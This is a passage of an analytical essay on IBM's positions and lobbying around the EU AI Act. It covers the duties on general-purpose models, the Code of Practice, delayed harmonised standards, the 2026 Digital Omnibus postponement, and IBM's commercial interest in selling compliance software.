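One of the brief's examples is a model that memorises private information, such as phone numbers or medical documents. If a bank builds a customer-service tool on that model, it can filter out anything that looks like a phone number. But the bank cannot search the training data to find out what else the model has memorised, or retrain the model without the private information, while the developer can. The brief goes too far in claiming that such harms "can only be addressed in the GPAI model itself", because the bank's filter helps. Its narrower point, that companies building on a model lack the developer's access, is much harder to dispute.

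In February 2024, IBM's AI Ethics Board made similar observations in a paper on the risks of these models, sponsored by Montgomery and Rossi, with New among the contributors. *Foundation models* (2024) warns that if a developer prepares training data badly, fixing the problem after deployment "might be insufficient for guaranteeing proper behavior". It adds that a request to delete personal data could force a company to retrain a model, and that missing information about the data makes risks harder to evaluate. These are good reasons for the law to place duties on developers, though IBM did not draw that conclusion. In a 2020 paper, IBM had called for responsibility to fall on whoever is better able to prevent the harm, and for faults in the training data that is generally the developer.

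The basic duties therefore fit a risk-based law better than critics say. They do not become stricter as risk increases, but they give companies information they need to comply with the use-based rules. A company that builds a hiring tool, for example, cannot document or test it properly without knowing how the underlying model works. The duties also resemble the transparency that IBM had asked for.

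The upper tier departs more clearly from precision regulation as IBM defined it, because a model can enter that tier before anyone uses it. The tier can still be called risk-based if a model's abilities are themselves a source of risk, for instance because one fault could spread to thousands of products at once. Computing power is a poor measure of that risk, but a regulator can apply it before a model reaches the market. Testing abilities directly would be better in principle, but Gebru and colleagues pointed out that researchers had not agreed on how to do it.

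### Why IBM could welcome the result

IBM may have made a concession. Three days before the deal, New was arguing against regulating the technology, and in March 2024 IBM praised a law that partly regulates it. But IBM has not said that it changed its mind about rules for models, and Krishna was still talking about regulating the "use case" in a May 2026 interview reported in Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*.

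Another explanation is that IBM had little to lose by supporting the agreement. The Granite estimate supports this for the upper tier, whose duties would fall on competitors with much larger models, and the basic duties were close to the transparency IBM had requested. However, a company with little to lose does not necessarily support regulation. Mistral's models were also small in 2023, and it released them openly, yet its co-founding adviser Cédric O called Parliament's stricter text "counterproductive". Mistral hoped to compete with the largest American developers, so it had more reason than IBM to worry about rules for the most capable models.

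The evidence best supports a third reading, that IBM judged the Act as a whole and the part it had argued against did not hurt it enough to change its view. Most of the law still classified AI by use, and it gave IBM much of what it had wanted on how duties were divided between companies. In March 2024 Montgomery also said the risk-based approach would help build "open and trustworthy AI ecosystems". This reading is inferred from what IBM praised, because the company has not explained how it weighed the rules for models.

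Others who welcomed the deal were more open about its faults. Two days after the deal, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called it "extremely important" in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, but criticised its treatment of foundation models and open source.

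## What IBM did and asked for once the Act was law

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its requirements were scheduled to start later. Over the next two years, IBM made voluntary commitments, lobbied over how the EU should apply the law, and sold software for complying with it. At least once, it put a request to lawmakers and an advertisement in the same paragraph.

### Advice and requests in 2024

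In May 2024, before the Act's official publication, Montgomery and Leclerc advised IBM's clients to start preparing immediately. They recommended three steps:

1. Make an inventory of every AI application in the organisation.
2. Assess the risks to find out which duties apply.
3. Follow the Act's technical standards.

The first two steps make sense under any risk-based law, since a company has to know about a hiring tool before it can classify it. Clients could not yet take the third step because the European standards bodies were still writing the standards.

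On 9 September 2024, when a new Commission was about to take office, Leclerc (2024) presented a six-part programme to lawmakers in *IBM unveils new Digital Policy Agenda for EU policymakers*. The full document, *Open, Collaborative, Competitive* (IBM, 2024), asked the EU to make the AI Act work before adopting more rules. In TechFinitive's *IBM pushes for EU to make AI open and collaborative*, Leclerc said the EU now had a robust law and should concentrate on "ensuring it works in practice". IBM did not ask the EU to repeal or delay any part of the Act.

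IBM asked for a close role for "AI companies such as IBM" in carrying out the law, including the drafting of codes and guidelines. It wanted the EU to favour open AI and to promote risk-based rules through bodies such as the OECD and the G7. It also asked the Commission and national authorities to both enforce the law and help companies comply with it. In the paragraph with that request, IBM promoted watsonx.governance, the compliance product it had released the year before.

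In the agenda, IBM also repeated its 2023 request that lawmakers distinguish between business models. It argued that suppliers to businesses work under contracts and have limited access to their clients' data, so they raise different problems from services for the public. This is a fair point about client data, but it is weaker for a hiring tool, because a rejected applicant is not a party to the contract between the supplier and the employer.

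### The AI Pact and the Code of Practice

IBM's first commitment under the new law was probably the AI Pact, the European Commission's voluntary scheme for early compliance. More than 100 companies signed its first pledges on 25 September 2024, and IBM appears to have been among them. Signatories promised to adopt a strategy for governing AI, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and teach their staff about AI. IBM was already recommending much of this to its clients, and the Pact carried no fines.

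The Code of Practice of July 2025 has more legal weight. It covers the duties on general-purpose AI models in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is optional, and signatories can withdraw at any time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, while other developers must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act and may face more requests for information.

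Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, that IBM was one of the first 26 signatories of the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists IBM without restriction and marks only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as having signed a single chapter. This suggests that IBM signed all three chapters, but the list may not mark developers that left out the safety and security chapter, which is optional for those that neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk.

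The answer makes little difference to IBM. Friedrich's *EU AI Act*, a September 2025 presentation in Oslo, put the largest of IBM's Granite models at 34 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb for training computation, IBM would have to train a model of that size on about 49 trillion tokens to reach the Act's threshold for systemic risk. IBM also released these models under an open-source licence, which exempts them from the documentation duties. The copyright chapter therefore probably required the most of IBM.

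IBM does not appear to have published its reasons for signing or any reservations. Jochen Friedrich, who handles IBM's technical relations, told his audience only that the company was an "early signatory" and that European standards would eventually replace the Code. Meta, which had launched the AI Alliance with IBM, is not on the Commission's list of signatories, but it had more at stake because it had trained a model above the threshold.

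### Harmonised standards and why their delay mattered

The Act sets out what high-risk systems must achieve and leaves most of the technical detail to harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, with companies, researchers and civil society groups taking part. The EU has regulated products this way since the 1980s, and Friedrich said IBM had decades of experience with it from hardware rules such as those on electrical safety.

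The Act requires a tool that ranks job applicants, for example, to keep logs automatically, but gives little detail on which events it should record. A harmonised standard can specify them. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a tool built to the standard meets the requirement. The developer can then usually assess the tool and declare that it conforms, without an outside certifier.

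A developer can also comply without the standards, but it then has to work out what the Act requires and persuade the authorities that it has done enough, and it risks a fine if it gets this wrong. When the standards are late, developers must still comply but lack the easiest way to prove it. Smaller developers probably suffer most, since they have fewer lawyers and engineers to interpret the requirements.

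The main high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Eleven months earlier, Friedrich warned that some standards might be late and that many drafts were too complex and "not implementable by industry" as they stood. He wanted more rigour from the drafting committees, and asked market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, to guide companies if the standards were not ready. He did not call for a delay, noting that changing the dates would require a new law and citing a report that the EU had ruled this out.

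IBM was also taking part in drafting the standards. Friedrich described its "deep involvement and high investment" in European and international standards work. The company's German subsidiary wrote in the German parliament's lobbying register that European standards should be largely identical to those of ISO, the international standards organisation (Bundestag, *Praxistaugliche nationale Implementierung des EU AI Acts*, 2026).

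A company that sells the same software around the world would save money under this arrangement, and so would its customers. But international standards may serve a different purpose from the EU's law. Friedrich's slides quote the Commission's objection to ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. The Commission told the standards bodies that it mainly helps organisations pursue their own goals, while the Act requires a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Other ISO standards might fit the Act better, but this example shows why Europe could not copy them all.

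IBM has promoted its ISO 42001 certificate for Granite as a source of confidence for customers in heavily regulated industries. The certificate may be useful evidence of how IBM runs its development work, but Friedrich bluntly described its limits in slides under the heading "Not for compliance with the EU AI Act".

If standards fail to arrive, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" of its own. In 2021 IBM had wanted to make such specifications a last resort, and in its 2024 agenda it urged the EU to work through international standards organisations instead of encouraging new specifications. If the EU followed that advice, it would have to handle late standards through official guidance or a delay.

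### The Digital Omnibus

Other companies were openly asking for a "two-year clock-stop" (Euronews, 2025), and Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, suggested a pause. In September 2025 Yvo Volman, a director at the Commission, told members of Parliament that an overall moratorium was "not on the table".

Two months later, on 19 November, the Commission proposed a partial one in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would amend the Act and postpone its high-risk duties. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explained that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), the original proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, with a maximum delay of 16 months.

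Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) gives the full timetable). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have applied. The final text set fixed dates, which Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement* lists:

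| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates let companies plan, but they also mean the duties will start even if the standards are still missing. Someone rejected by a hiring tool in early 2027 can still rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, but the tool's developer does not yet have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, logs or human oversight. The Omnibus left the Act's earlier bans and the duties on general-purpose models in force.

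EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises the amendment's other changes. The amendment banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. It also clarified when the AI Office, the supervisor within the Commission, oversees a system whose developer also made the underlying model. IBM builds products on its own Granite models, so it could deal with one European authority for some of them. This partly addresses its 2021 complaint about separate national authorities. But the benefit is limited because national authorities keep control in areas such as financial institutions and law enforcement, and banks are among IBM's main customers.

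IBM does not appear to have taken a public position on the Omnibus. Its published statements neither clearly support nor clearly oppose the delay, though it may have answered a Commission consultation or lobbied privately.

In April 2026, during the negotiations over the Omnibus, IBM's entry on the AI Act in the German lobbying register still welcomed the law and its risk-based approach. But IBM had probably not revised the text for some time, because it also called on the Commission to begin discussing codes of practice soon, though the Code had been published nine months earlier. The company's general entry from July 2026, the Bundestag's *IBM Deutschland GmbH* (2026), describes a separate project on EU digital policy, in which IBM asked for evidence-based impact assessments of new laws, open source and an open approach to standards, and did not mention a delay.

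IBM's earlier requests suggest that it would have had little reason to object to the delay. In 2021 it asked for more than 24 months so that standards would be ready, and the Omnibus extended the period for stand-alone systems to 40 months for much the same reason. But IBM could still have disliked the change if it had already spent money on meeting the original date.

Trade associations were more outspoken than IBM. Bitkom, whose members include IBM's German subsidiary, had called for simpler rules in *AI Act Simplification* (2025) and later welcomed the Commission's proposal (Bitkom, 2026). In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE called the pause necessary because compliance was "not realistically possible" without standards, guidance and working authorities, but criticised the Commission for bundling it with only modest changes to the rules. IBM's membership of DIGITALEUROPE is unconfirmed.

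These are the associations' opinions, and IBM says in *Positions and associations* that an association's views may differ from its own. The company also says that it raises its disagreements inside the association and sometimes in public. It does not seem to have disagreed publicly with Bitkom over the Omnibus, but that is at most weak evidence that it agrees.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes were "more cosmetic than real", so Brussels had only gained time. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that businesses found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo's criticism is strong if the requirements themselves are the problem. But if the problem is missing standards, which was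 Friedrich's main concern, extra time is a reasonable remedy, provided the standards bodies use it.

### IBM's interest in selling compliance

IBM earns money by helping other companies comply with the Act. It praised the law and recommended its watsonx.governance software in the same March 2024 press release. According to Friedrich's slides, the software includes a questionnaire that helps a customer work out whether the Act applies to an AI system and which risk category the system belongs to. It also keeps an inventory of AI systems, collects their technical documentation, logs their outputs and monitors them for bias and falling accuracy. The inventory and the questionnaire match the first two steps that Montgomery and Leclerc recommended in May 2024, although they did not mention the product in their article.

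Customers should check such sales material against the law. One slide that matches the product's functions to the Act cites Article 61 on monitoring after sale and Article 52 on transparency. Those numbers come from the Commission's 2021 draft. In the adopted Act, the provisions are Articles 72 and 50. Friedrich showed the slide more than a year after the final text came out. A customer who followed it would look up the wrong duties, though the software itself may not contain the same mistake.

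IBM was still drawing attention to weak AI governance in October 2026. Its *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) announced research finding that AI incidents were reaching boardrooms across Europe and the Middle East while companies' governance lagged behind their use of AI. The finding may well be right, but IBM has a commercial interest in it because it sells a remedy for weak governance.

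All this gives reason to suspect that IBM supports regulation because regulation creates customers, and its part in writing standards strengthens the suspicion. Friedrich said that IBM draws on the draft European standards for watsonx.governance, and he presented the company's knowledge of them as a benefit to clients. IBM staff can help shape a technical requirement, and the company can prepare a product for it before most potential buyers have read the draft. Other companies can join the standards committees too, which limits the advantage, but small firms often cannot spare the staff.

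IBM published its precision regulation paper in January 2020, almost four years before it released watsonx.governance. This rules out the charge that IBM invented the policy to sell that product, but IBM may still have had other commercial motives. It had launched a cloud service for detecting bias in AI models in 2018, and its 2020 paper called for bias testing. IBM's Chris Padilla had also described compliance with standards as a possible selling point.

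IBM's detailed requests are better evidence in its favour. IBM asked for a narrower definition of AI, fewer high-risk uses in human resources and a longer transition, and Friedrich complained that the draft standards were too complex. These changes would have reduced, or at least postponed, demand for compliance products, whereas a company that cared only about selling compliance software would want a broad law with complicated requirements and early deadlines. The requests also served IBM's larger interest as an AI developer that has to follow the rules itself. The market for compliance software probably explains why IBM advertised its support for the Act so readily, but it explains much less about what IBM asked the EU to change.
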